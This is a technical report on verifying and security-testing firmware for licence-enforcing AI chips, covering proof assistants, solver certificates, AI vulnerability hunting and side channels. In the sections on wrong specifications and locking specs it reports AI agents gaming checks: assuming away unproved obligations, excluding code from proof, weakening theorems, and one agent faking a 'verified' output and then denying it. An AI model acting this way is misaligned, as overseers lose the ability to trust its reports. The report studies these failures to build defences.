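These systems give a rough idea of the size of a guarantee processor's firmware. The message parser, licence counter and updater might take several hundred lines, like the Ledger examples. A kernel to isolate them could be about as large as seL4 or xv6. Philipp's cryptographic library has 33,100 lines, but it includes many schemes, and a guarantee processor needs perhaps one or two signature schemes, a hash function and a cipher. The total would then be around 10,000 to 20,000 lines, plus any code for more ambitious rules about AI training. Agents have already handled systems in this size range, though no single study has combined full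 correctness, cryptography, confidentiality and progress.

In some ways the work should be easier than it was for xv6. A guarantee processor doesn't need pipes, user-created directories or arbitrary programs, and four of the ten kernel bugs were in the file system. Designers can also choose a processor architecture that has a formal model, such as RISC-V, which OpenTitan and Caliptra both use.

The closest functional precedent for a licence block may be a garage-door opener that Kaashoek and Zeldovich cite, since both act only on an authorised message. The opener's hand-written proof connects a cryptographic server's machine code to a verified processor design, so the theorem covers the signals entering and leaving the device. The opener runs one task on one core without interrupts, and a licence checker could be equally simple if designers gave it its own processor.

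Rules about AI workloads have no such precedent. To enforce a limit on training computation, for example, the guarantee processor must identify all the traffic from one training run and count it correctly at full network speed. Agents might prove that the code implements a given counting rule, but engineers first have to find a rule that an owner cannot evade by splitting the run or disguising its traffic.

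Firmware on today's accelerators is even harder to verify because it spans many control processors and contains much code that was not designed for proof. The xv6 result is encouraging because its code was not designed for proof either, but the researchers had the source, a public model of the processor and permission to fix what they found. On an accelerator, only the manufacturer is likely to have all three. If the control processors use a private instruction set, the manufacturer would first have to write a formal model of it and test that model against the RTL.

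## Wrong specifications and agents that evade the check

A machine-checked proof of licence firmware can mislead in two ways. The specification may omit or misstate something important, so that vulnerable firmware still meets it. Or the agent may have changed what is proved by weakening the theorem, adding an assumption or excluding difficult code. Both happened in the Ada/SPARK and xv6 projects.

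### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Philipp's Ada/SPARK collection includes a prototype of SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to remote machines. Two computers opening an SSH connection first agree on a shared secret, K, and a hash of their exchange, H. Each then derives its encryption keys by hashing K, H, a letter that identifies the key, and a session identifier, in that order. The agent swapped H and the letter. GNATprove still proved every obligation, because none of them concerned the order of the fields. The opening handshake with OpenSSH, an independent implementation, also appeared to work, since that stage depends only on H. The first encrypted packet then decrypted incorrectly, which revealed the error.

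The collection's version of FrodoKEM, a post-quantum key exchange that comes in several sizes, had a similar fault. The agent's encoder packed two bits of the message into each coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest size. The encoder was proved free of run-time errors and passed the published test values for the smallest size, so only the test values for the larger sizes revealed the fault.

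A new licence protocol has no existing counterpart to OpenSSH or the published values. Suppose one agent writes both the chip's firmware and the authoriser's signing software, and leaves the nonce out of the bytes that the signature covers. The two programs work together, but the owner can reuse an old licence by pasting in a fresh nonce. The theorem `no_free_allowance` may still hold if the same agent defined what counts as a valid signature.

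### What the model leaves out

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library, and verified it in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any file under a gigabyte returns the original data. On its own, this theorem would also hold if both functions left the data unchanged. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes testing the code with Claude. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that an attacking agent would not give up early. Claude then tested the code with fuzzers, which run a program on huge numbers of altered inputs, and found no memory errors in the verified code in 105 million runs.

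It did find two bugs outside the proofs. One was in the code that reads archive files, which had no theorems. This code tries to allocate as much memory as the file's header specifies, so a 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes crashes the program. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. The runtime adds 24 bytes to each request for a byte array. If a program requests 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum wraps round to 23, and the program then reads the file into a 23-byte buffer.

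These results are good evidence that proof works where engineers apply it. They also suggest two places to look for holes in licence firmware: the message parser, if nobody has proved it correct, and the runtime or interpreter that executes the proven logic.

Leaving a debug port out of the specification is more serious. In the Rocq sketch, `step` takes one event at a time. Suppose the engineers define four kinds of event: an incoming licence, a completed operation, a clock tick and a restart. The theorem then covers every sequence of these events. But the chip also has a port through which a technician can write to memory, and no event represents such a write. The proof that the counter is correct therefore holds even if anyone with a cable can set the allowance to its maximum.

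If the engineers add an event that writes any value to any address, the proof fails until the design locks the port. The same applies to every other way of reaching the counter, such as a direct memory transfer from the host or a write by another control processor. Rocq can't detect a missing event, so someone who knows the chip has to compare the list of events with the hardware.

### How agents weakened the question

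In Philipp's first attempt at ML-KEM, another post-quantum scheme, the agent could not prove some obligations. It bypassed them with `pragma Assume`, which makes the prover take a statement as true, and reported success. A human reviewer noticed. Philipp added a rule against this to the agent's written instructions, and the agent then marked many pieces of code `SPARK_Mode => Off`, which excludes them from proof. That setting is legitimate in some places, such as code that handles network sockets, so Philipp could not ban it outright and relied on human review.

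The xv6 agents did similar things. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked for a proof of the function that allocates records for new files, the agent changed the kernel's source and added an axiom, which hid a bug it had not noticed. The researchers discarded the work and started again with a more precise goal. Early in the project, when each function's specification and proof were in the same file, agents also changed specifications to make the proofs easier, sometimes so much that the specifications no longer guaranteed anything.

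Kaashoek and Zeldovich discovered one gap only near the end, when they asked an agent to archive the documents for completed tasks. They expected all the tasks to be complete, but the agent replied that one was not. The theorem that the file system survives power failures was vacuous, because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. An agent had recorded this earlier in a bullet point in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full. A theorem about licences could fail in the same way if it assumed that every restart cleared the record of used nonces and cancelled every old licence.

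It is hard to tell whether such cases are honest mistakes or attempts to pass the check by any means, but the defences are much the same for both.

### Listing the axioms

Proof assistants can list every assumption a theorem relies on. The xv6 project's automatic build does this for the main theorem, and the final list has three axioms: a standard one about functions and two that the processor model needs for a special type of memory access. A reviewer would easily notice an axiom about allocating files in that list. In SPARK, the equivalent check is to search for assumptions and for code excluded from proof.

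A list of the axioms a proof uses can expose a false proof, as a prank proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used a mismatch in how Lean handled text. When asked for one byte from a position far beyond the end of a string, Lean's logic gave an empty string, but its compiled code returned the whole string. Together, the two results "prove" that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from that contradiction. The list of axioms exposed the trick because it had an extra entry for trusting the compiler.

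The list of axioms doesn't help if the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs, has a bug. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof and listed no axioms, and that Nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted it too. Nanoda did not have Lean's bug, but according to *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), Kumar's proof also exploited an unrelated bug in Nanoda.

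Another programmer traced the trick to the kernel within three days, and Lean's developers fixed it the same day. Three days before Kumar's post, they had released a fix for a different kernel bug, which a researcher found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, expects more cases like these because AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels", as Brossard quotes him.

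To exploit either bug, the proof's author had to run a malicious program inside Lean. Reviewers can avoid much of that danger with Comparator, a tool that extracts the finished proof as plain data and compares its theorem with a trusted copy without loading the author's compiled files. Comparator protected against the first bug but not the one that Kumar used.

In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026), two formal-methods practitioners bet $256 on whether, within a year, a false AI-written proof would pass Comparator and then withstand at least 48 hours of expert attention. Both expect more kernel bugs. The one betting on the forgery argues that companies will train models to get proofs past Lean, and that such training reliably produces models that cheat. His opponent thinks a forgery needs unusual constructions that show up when people inspect the proof from several angles.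 In the Collatz case, anyone who reviewed the proof could find the cheat. A forgery buried in a million lines would be harder to spot, and a licence circuit that relied on it could reach tape-out before anyone found the forgery.

An axiom audit therefore leaves the kernel and the command that lists the axioms in the trusted computing base. Checking each proof with several independent kernels would help, since a forger would need a single false proof that all of them accept. Researchers are also trying to verify a Lean kernel in the lean4lean project, which is unfinished.

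### Locking the source and the specification

After the early trouble with shared files, Kaashoek and Zeldovich moved each specification into its own file. Most of these files do not need a strict lock, because the main proof exposes conflicts between them. For example, the kernel has two routes for sending text to the console. Agents proved each route correct, but each proof assumed sole control of the same device, so the main proof failed. The conflict was a real bug, because the two routes could overflow the device's buffer if they ran at once. The main theorem, its definitions, the hardware model and the source code do need a lock.

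*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, November 2026) describes a stricter arrangement. A person and several reviewing agents approve each specification, and software then blocks the implementing agents from editing it. Each program comes with a list of everything that has not been proved, and a tool compares the list with the code. A separate agent repeats every check from a clean start, because an agent's evidence about its own work does not count.

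Philipp then tested these rules by planting defects and found six gaps. The lock stopped agents from using their editing tools on a specification but not from changing the same file with an ordinary shell command. The search for hidden assumptions missed one in an included file and another split across two lines. Tests that checked nothing also passed. One attacking agent altered the code that prints the result, so that a certain setting made the program print "verified" for a proof it had rejected. In its final report, the agent said it had created nothing.

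The repaired rules stopped every planted defect, although this is a weak test because Philipp designed the repairs for those defects. The guards still run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them probably could. For licence firmware, a simpler protection is to run the final check on a machine that the agents cannot reach. That machine would take only the code and the proof from the agents and supply the approved theorem, definitions and hardware model itself. Its software and administrators would be part of the trusted computing base, along with the approved files.

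### Independent tests

A test is much less useful if the agent that misread the standard also wrote the test. Philipp suggests reviving N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from the same standard and compare results. This used to cost too much for most projects, but agents make extra versions cheap. For a licence scheme, one group could write the firmware and another the authoriser's software, sharing only the written protocol. The missing nonce would probably show up when one side accepted a signature that the other rejected.

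Separate versions of a hardware model can also expose errors. When an agent moved the xv6 proof from Rocq to Lean, it found that the Lean version of the processor model handled "A and B" wrongly. The model should evaluate B only if A is true, but the Lean version evaluated B even when A was false, and so made any changes to the processor's state that B contained.

It is hard to make versions independent when the same model writes all of them. Nearly all the agents in Philipp's November study ran on one model, and the paper concedes that separate sessions do not make errors independent. If all the agents misread something in the same way, the error would go unnoticed. Using models from different companies would reduce this risk, and rival states would probably insist on it anyway. The written protocol would still have to be trusted, because every version could follow it faithfully and reproduce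 its mistakes.

### Checking the solver's answer

Suppose GNATprove uses one of its automatic solvers to search for a case in which the allowance rises without a licence. If the solver finds one, anyone can test it. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that no such case exists, there is nothing to test, and GNATprove treats the result as proof. But solvers are large programs, and they sometimes return "unsatisfiable" when a case does exist. In November 2026, Philipp reported soundness defects in five solvers and in three of the programs that check solvers' proofs.

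A solver can instead supply a certificate, which lists its reasoning in steps small enough for a simple program to check. Take four statements about two facts, x and y, each of which is either true or false:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate needs two more lines. Line 5 is "x", with a note to use lines 1 and 2. If x were false, line 1 would make y true, and line 2 would then fail. Line 6 is a contradiction, with a note to use lines 5, 3 and 4. Since x is true by line 5, line 3 makes y true, and line 4 then fails. The checker never has to search because each line lists the earlier lines it needs. This keeps the checker small enough to prove that it never accepts a false certificate.

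Philipp's agents wrote and proved such checkers for several kinds of solver. They wrote most of them twice, once in Isabelle and once in Rust with a verifier called Verus. But Verus relies on a solver, Z3, without checking its answers, so the agents had Z3 produce certificates while Verus verified 20 programs, including the Rust checkers. The checkers accepted all 3,726 of Z3's answers, and the extra checking took about as long as the verification. The other 17 programs were small examples from the project's own development, so the result does not show how much of an ordinary firmware project the method would cover.

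A certificate establishes whether the solver's answer to a query is correct, but the tool may have generated the wrong query. Philipp's agents built a validator for the last step of the translation from program to query. It reported complete success throughout development, yet independent reviewers rejected the underlying specification four times. In the fourth round, they found that two programs split a specially written symbol differently, which allowed a false claim to be certified.

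Earlier steps of the translation are still unchecked, and Philipp knows of three bugs in them that let Verus accept false statements. The trusted computing base no longer includes the solvers, but it still includes the compilers, the first part of Verus, several file readers and the specifications.

### Describing everything a caller can do

A theorem about firmware also depends on assumptions about how the firmware will be used. Anthropic and the company Theorem took a shortcut in OSS-Verify, a system that *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes and criticises. Many open-source libraries already have fuzz harnesses, small programs that feed them random data. OSS-Verify turns each harness into a theorem that the compiled program cannot crash on any input under 64 megabytes, and Claude proves it in Rocq. To discourage agents from rewriting a program so that it trivially cannot crash,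 the system penalises changes to the code and logs them for audit. OSS-Verify has covered 239 harnesses from 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs.

A fuzz harness usually makes one fixed sequence of calls. Lim and colleagues give the example of a library with calls to open a block of data, read from it and close it. The library should limit each read to the data that remains, but it uses the total size. The harness reads only once, from the start of the block, where the two limits are equal, so the proof succeeds. But a program that makes two consecutive 40-byte reads from a 64-byte block runs 16 bytes past the end.

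Their remedy is a harness whose input also determines which library functions it calls. Each pair of bytes selects an operation and its argument, and a few rules prevent misuse, such as reading from a block that hasn't been opened. A proof would then cover every caller that obeys the rules. Agents drafted such harnesses for 29 libraries, and the researchers reviewed them. On average, the new harnesses call 89.3 per cent of a library's functions, compared with 22.1 per cent for the old ones. Nobody has yet completed proofs with the new harnesses, which will be harder because they need an invariant that holds after any number of calls.

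Only the licence firmware calls its cryptographic library, so engineers can assume that calls to the library follow its rules and then prove that the firmware obeys them. They can't assume that the chip's owner will follow any rules, so a harness for the owner's side should allow every message in every order, with restarts and power cuts in between.

The harness becomes part of the trusted computing base, so people have to be able to read it. Lim and colleagues left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two widely used cryptographic libraries, because each has more than 2,000 functions and a harness for it would be too large to review properly. This is a good reason for licence firmware to include only the few cryptographic functions it needs.

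### Whether rival states could review the same specification

The three largest efforts differ in what a reviewer still has to trust.

| Work | Statement to review | Model of the machine | Tools to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| xv6 | Console theorem and its definitions | RISC-V processor, memory, devices and power | Rocq's kernel and axiom list; the translator for the processor model; a script that reads the compiled kernel |
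| OSS-Verify | Fuzz harness and the theorem made from it | RISC-V and a single-threaded Linux process | Rocq's kernel and the computer that runs it |
| Zero-trust checkers | Locked specifications and their copies in Verus | None, because the proofs stop at the source code | Isabelle; the first part of Verus; compilers; file readers; code that prints results; the guards on locked files |

The AI that wrote the code and proofs is not in the table, so two rival states could use firmware written by an AI that only one of them, or neither, trusts. Ideally, each state would check the proof with a kernel its own engineers wrote and convert the compiled firmware into Rocq or Lean with its own script. The two states have to agree on the specification and the model of the chip.

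The state that issues licences would check the specification for ways to compute without a licence, while the state that owns the chips would worry about firmware that refuses valid licences in a crisis or copies its models. `no_free_allowance` protects only the issuer, since firmware that permanently stopped working on a secret date would satisfy it. Philipp found the same gap in a specification for one of the checkers, which requires every certificate the checker accepts to be sound. A checker that rejected good certificates on a hidden signal, or copied its input to a hidden output, would still meet that specification.

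The owner would therefore ask for at least two more theorems: that a valid licence always raises the allowance, and that the owner's data never reaches any output outside an agreed list. These would make the specification longer, and confidentiality is the hardest of the three to state and prove, but most hidden triggers in the firmware's logic would then violate one of the theorems. Each state could also have its own engineers and AI models try to write harmful firmware that meets the draft specification. If they succeeded, the other side could check the firmware for itself, even if it distrusted the model that wrote it. Failing to find any would be weaker evidence, since a state might conceal a loophole it hoped to use.

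The definitions need as much scrutiny as the theorems. The two bettors recommend treating every new definition as mathematicians would treat a new axiom, and most of the licence theorem's meaning is in `accepts` and the list of events. If the states wrote these before anyone wrote the firmware, and kept them to a few pages, both could read every line. The hardware model would be far longer. For a RISC-V control processor, they could start from the public model and test it against real chips, as the xv6 researchers did. For a private design, the manufacturer would have to disclose enough for both states to build or check a model. Even then, a state that did not make the chips would have to verify that the silicon matches the model and that each chip runs the firmware both sides approved.

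## Finding vulnerabilities in firmware, drivers and processors

Proofs will cover only part of the code on a governed chip. On today's accelerators, licence firmware would share the chip with boot code, management firmware and control processors that nobody has proved correct, and it would take requests from a driver on the owner's computer. Engineers protect unproved code mainly by finding and fixing its flaws. AI agents have made finding flaws much faster but can still miss some, and a single missed flaw may unlock every chip of the same model.

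### How an agent looks for a flaw

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how they used it to search for flaws in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection. The model first rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain a vulnerability. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that interprets data from the internet might get a 5. Separate agents then take one file each, starting with the highest rated. Each agent reads the code, forms a hypothesis about what could go wrong and runs the program to test it. It then either reports a bug, with a demonstration, or states that it found none. A final agent reads each report and judges whether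 the bug is real and worth attention.

In licence firmware, the message parser would rank near the top of the code to search for flaws. An agent might suspect that the parser trusts the length written in a message, so it would write a test with a wrong length and run it with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it touches memory it should not. If the program stops, the flaw is real, and the agent can propose a patch that rejects such messages, then rerun the test. This check is very reliable. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that an earlier model had found, all of them were real. But the tool can't detect firmware that accepts the same licence twice, because that mistake doesn't involve accessing forbidden memory.

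Agents can also find flaws that random testing rarely reaches. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have fuzzed for years. FFmpeg numbers the slices of a video frame with a 32-bit counter but stores the numbers in a table of 16-bit entries, where 65,535 means "no slice". If a frame has enough slices, one of them gets the number 65,535, and the decoder can't distinguish it from "no slice". Searching FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000. Licence firmware would have a similar flaw if one value of its counter meant "not yet set" and the owner could make the counter reach that value.

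Firmware is harder to test this way because it depends on particular hardware. Microsoft built an emulator called Cornelius for the TDX Module, the Intel firmware on which researchers tried automatic verifiers. Hania, Villard and colleagues (2024) explain in *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* that Cornelius runs the firmware on an ordinary Windows computer. It can save the machine's state, so a fuzzer can return to the same point for each new input. It also checks whether the firmware follows chosen security rules as it runs, which can catch errors that AddressSanitizer would miss.

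Somebody still has to supply those rules. In *FM-AGENT*, Ding, Wang and Chen (2026) had a model infer what each function should do from the code that calls it. In one example, a compiler function meant to recognise C keywords wrongly rejects any word that doesn't start with one of 16 characters. When a model described the function from the function's own code, it repeated the mistake as a requirement. The callers' code implied that the function should recognise every keyword, which exposed the bug. FM-Agent reports a suspected bug only after producing an input to the whole program that triggers it. It found 522 new bugs in AI-written systems of 11,000 to 143,000 lines, taking no more than two days for each system.

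FM-Agent doesn't handle concurrent code. Like BMC-Agent, it relies on existing callers, so it suits a chip's internal functions better than those the owner can call.

### Comparing a processor with a reference model

Correct firmware is little help if the processor running it fails to enforce memory protection. Processor fuzzing searches for such faults by running short, partly random programs on a simulation of the processor's RTL and on a reference model, a simpler program that computes what the instruction set requires. After each instruction, the fuzzer compares the registers, memory and any errors raised in the simulation with those in the reference model. It keeps the programs that exercised new parts of the design and alters them to create new tests.

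One of these programs might lock the memory that holds the allowance and then try to write to it just as an interrupt arrives. The reference model raises an error and leaves the allowance unchanged. If the simulated chip changes the allowance, the fuzzer has found a serious flaw, triggered by a combination of events that nobody thought to write a rule about.

Many mismatches are harmless because instruction sets leave some results to the designer. A language model could do the tedious work of sorting the mismatches, and could also write programs to reach states that random programs miss. An engineer can confirm either result in simulation. But the reference model may itself be wrong, as the xv6 researchers found with the official RISC-V model. It also usually doesn't specify how long an instruction takes, so a design can match it perfectly and still leak a key through timing.

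The same method works for a licence block. Its reference model could be a short program that follows the six steps of the licence cycle, and the fuzzer would send the same messages and resets to both the program and the block. Inspectors could later run similar tests on finished chips. Those tests would be much faster than simulation, but they would show only the chip's outputs.

### What the large trials found

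The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested whether software could find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition, describes the entries as fully autonomous systems that use language models to do this in real C and Java projects. In the August 2025 final, the seven teams' systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). A year earlier, the semi-finalists had found 37 per cent. Patches took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

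The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. CyberScoop reported that they patched 11 of the 12 in Java but none of the six in C. Six is a small sample, but most firmware is written in C, so the patching results may not carry over to firmware.

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving Mythos Preview to defenders, was far larger. According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, where the model rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6 per cent to be real flaws and 62.4 per cent to deserve the high or critical rating. One was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices, and would have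 let an attacker forge certificates. A comparable fault in licence firmware could let an owner forge licences.

It is less clear how much of this success was due to the new model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it (turning it into a working attack). Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend on a combined index of about 15 benchmarks, mostly of exploitation. The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. At 21 large organisations, the number of recorded high and critical vulnerabilities was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the increase may be partly due to more searching.

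The curl project is a better test because its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos Preview's advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* denies that Mythos finds more than other models and criticises Anthropic for withholding details.

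This dispute matters less to a chip maker than it might seem. If earlier models were nearly as good at finding flaws, the maker can do much of the search with a model anyone can buy. The ability to exploit flaws also helps defenders, because a working exploit shows engineers which reported flaws are real. Attackers can use the same tools, and Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could work on software without its source code.

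### Three reviews of Intel TDX

The large trials mostly concerned operating systems, browsers and libraries. Intel's TDX is closer to licence firmware because, like that firmware, it must resist whoever controls the host computer. Outside experts have reviewed TDX three times. Google Project Zero (2023) announced the first review, which covered code that Intel had not yet released. The review lasted nine months, according to *Google researchers found multiple security issues in Intel TDX* (Paganini, 2023). Microsoft and Intel carried out the second. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports the third, in which Google's researchers used Gemini models.

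| Review | Version | Time | Main methods | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero | 1.0, before release | Nine months | Expert review and static analysis | 10 |
| Hania and colleagues | 1.5 | Four months | Expert review and the Cornelius emulator | 6 |
| Swidowski and colleagues | 1.5 | Five months | Expert review, custom test tools and Gemini | 5 |

The second review found that a host could forge a virtual machine's attestation report while moving the machine between servers. A helper program protected the report during the move, but the evidence that the helper was trustworthy came from the same report. Intel changed the firmware to keep its own record of which helper it had used. Any scheme that relies on attestation could contain a similar circular dependency, and AddressSanitizer would not detect it.

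Google's second team found another serious flaw in the same migration feature. The firmware checked a virtual machine's settings as they arrived but did not check the complete set at the end, and another function could change them in between. This could give the host access to all of the virtual machine's private data. Intel added a state that blocks that function once a transfer has begun. Microsoft's experts had concentrated on this feature only about a year earlier. Version 1.5 had also added 34,862 lines of code, much of it for features that licence firmware would not need.

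The researchers used Gemini mainly to look for Spectre flaws. These arise when a processor wrongly predicts which way a program will branch, briefly runs the wrong instructions and leaves traces of secret data. The researchers gave the model the source code, the specification and a description of the pattern: an input the attacker controls, a branch that checks it, and a later step that depends on the secret. They also asked it to check whether Intel had already added a defence. A faster model then summarised the results. Two conventional analysis tools, Frama-C and CodeQL, had found little.

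Swidowski and colleagues note that the firmware suited a language model because it depends on only one outside library and puts each function that a caller can use in a separate file. Designers of licence firmware could copy both features. *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026) reports that the review also produced 35 lesser weaknesses, bugs and suggestions. People, custom tools and Gemini all worked on the same code, so the five vulnerabilities do not show what the model could have found alone.

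A governance scheme would also need to rank some of these bugs differently. The Google team showed that a host can force the TDX Module to shut down. Intel reasonably does not plan to change this, because a host could just as easily turn off the whole server. But a crash, like a stall, could leave a governed chip computing without its limit, so reviewers need to know that the owner may benefit from a crash.

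### Asking for a counterexample

How engineers phrase a request can matter as much as which model they use. Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, compared ordinary code review with formal methods on several bugs in its own designs and programs. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed a design for checking account balances and missed an error. It found the error when the engineers asked it to prove the design correct in Rocq.

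Claude Opus 4.8 later found that error in an ordinary review but repeatedly missed a bug in C++ code that had crashed a test machine. The engineers then gave it a formal specification of the code and asked for an informal proof. The proof it wrote was wrong, but it found the bug when they asked for a counterexample in the same conversation. The company found another error only when it proved the C++ code itself. Opus 4.8 had missed that error even after a hint about what type to look for.

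This was a handful of trials on one company's blockchain, and Category Labs says the sample is too small for firm conclusions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also found the first error by ordinary review. Still, a plausible reason for the pattern is that a specification gives the model exact requirements to try to break, so it doesn't have to work out what counts as an error, as it would when asked only to review code.

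The company now writes the specification, asks agents for counterexamples, fixes the design and repeats this until they find none. It asks for a proof only after that, because agents can spend days trying to prove something false. Engineers could follow the same steps, without the proof, for firmware that is too large to prove correct. For example, they might ask an agent to find any sequence of messages, restarts and power cuts that raises the allowance without an accepted licence. They could easily test each answer in an emulator that models the hardware involved.

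### How many flaws remain

A long list of bugs may mean that a search was thorough or that the code was very bad. To tell these apart, engineers can borrow a method that biologists use to count animals, called capture-recapture. Suppose that two teams review the same firmware without sharing results. The first finds 40 bugs and the second finds 30, of which 24 are on both lists. The second team therefore found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60 per cent. If it found 60 per cent of all the bugs as well, its 30 bugs are 60 per cent of the total:

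N = (40 × 30) / 24 = 50

The teams know of 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different bugs, so about four remain.

This calculation assumes that each review finds bugs independently of the other. Two similar models violate that assumption because they have probably learned from much of the same code and tend to notice and overlook the same mistakes. The overlap is then too large, and since the calculation divides by the overlap, its estimate of the total is too low.

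Suppose the firmware has 100 bugs, of which 50 are easy for both models to find and 50 are impossible for either. The first model finds 80 per cent of the easy bugs, which is 40, and the second finds 60 per cent, which is 30. If the two models' chances of finding each easy bug are independent, both find 50 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 24 of the same bugs. These counts give the same estimate of 50 as before, but 54 bugs remain unfound instead of four. If the chances had been independent across all 100 bugs, reviews that found 40 and 30 would have shared only about 12.

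The estimate will instead be too high if the two teams divide the files between them, because they will find few of the same bugs. Anthropic's method of giving each agent a different file is sensible for finding bugs, but it suits this calculation only if each complete search covers every file.

Better estimates of how many flaws remain would come from combining searchers that tend to miss different things, such as a language model, a fuzzer and a human expert who knows the hardware. Another check is to plant flaws, as in mutation testing, and count how many are found. The AI Cyber Challenge result of 86 per cent was measured this way, but planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. Neither method would count a type of flaw that every searcher overlooks. Reducing 50 bugs to four would be a great success in ordinary software, but in a licence scheme the number left matters less than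 whether any of them lets a chip compute without a licence, because owners could share a single such flaw.

### Flaws an update can fix and flaws it cannot

Finding flaws is now often quicker than fixing them. By late May 2026, developers had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. Some maintainers asked the company to report more slowly. Five months into the project, VulnCheck, a security company, counted 202 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, or 0.8 per cent of all findings. Anthropic had reported only 9.8 per cent of the findings to developers. These counts probably miss some unannounced patches. Companies that fix their own code move faster. In three weeks, they used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. A chip maker would also be fixing its own code, but it would have to test each change on real hardware.

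If the flaw is in firmware, the manufacturer can sign and distribute a corrected version. Intel did this for the flaws found in Google's second review, shipping the repaired TDX Module to customers between September and December 2025, before it published the details on 10 February 2026 (Intel, 2026). Drivers are even easier to update, but the owner controls them, so updating them would not protect a licence scheme.

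The old firmware still has a valid signature, so the chip also needs rollback protection. It stores the lowest acceptable version number in memory whose value can only increase, such as a row of fuses. Suppose release 7 fixes a flaw in release 6. After release 7 has started correctly, the chip burns a fuse to raise the minimum from 6 to 7, and the boot code then rejects release 6. Manufacturers need to choose carefully when to raise the minimum, because the chip can't return to release 6 if release 7 turns out to be faulty.

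Rollback protection does not help if an owner never installs release 7. TDX also has attestation reports, which would help here because they include a security version number for each component. After disclosing a serious flaw, Intel can make older versions show up as less secure. Swidowski and colleagues describe this as a way for customers to decide which machines to trust. In a licensing scheme, the authoriser could refuse new licences to any chip that does not report the latest firmware. This works only if the old flaw did not expose the chip's attestation key. An owner who has that key can sign a false version number, so the authoriser would have to stop trusting the key.

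The first code that a chip runs is usually in read-only memory, which no update can change. Later firmware can work around some flaws in that code, for example by avoiding a faulty feature, but not a flaw that lets an owner run other code before the later firmware loads. Updates can't change a licence block's circuits either. If a flaw there lets a chip run without licences, the authoriser can't stop it by withholding them. In these cases, the remaining choices are to replace the chips or rely on inspections.

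Designers therefore have good reason to keep read-only boot code very small and to focus most of their proofs and vulnerability searches on it before tape-out. The version number check belongs in this code, but even a correct check fails if an owner can make the chip skip the comparison by disturbing its power supply.

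## Side-channel leakage and induced faults

In a laboratory, the owner of a governed chip can record how long the chip takes to sign a message, how much power it draws and what electromagnetic field it emits. These recordings can reveal a key even if the firmware has a complete proof of correctness. The owner can also disturb the chip so that correct firmware does the wrong thing. AI tools have become very good at analysing the recordings, and they can help write and check the defences.

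### How measurements reveal a key

Some of Petrie's licence blocks share a secret key with the authoriser. Suppose each licence for such a block carries a 16-byte code that only someone with the key can compute, and the block compares it with the expected code one byte at a time:

```
for (int i = 0; i < 16; i++)
  if (code[i] != expected[i]) return REFUSED;
```

The loop stops at the first wrong byte, so a guess takes slightly longer to fail if its first byte is right. An owner can try all 256 values of the first byte, keep the slowest and move on to the next byte. If the nonce stays the same, this takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, although the owner may have to time each one repeatedly. Guessing the whole code at once could take 2¹²⁸ guesses. Paul Kocher published the first timing attacks in 1996, as *DALC-CT* (2026) recounts, and showed that they could recover RSA and Diffie–Hellman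 keys.

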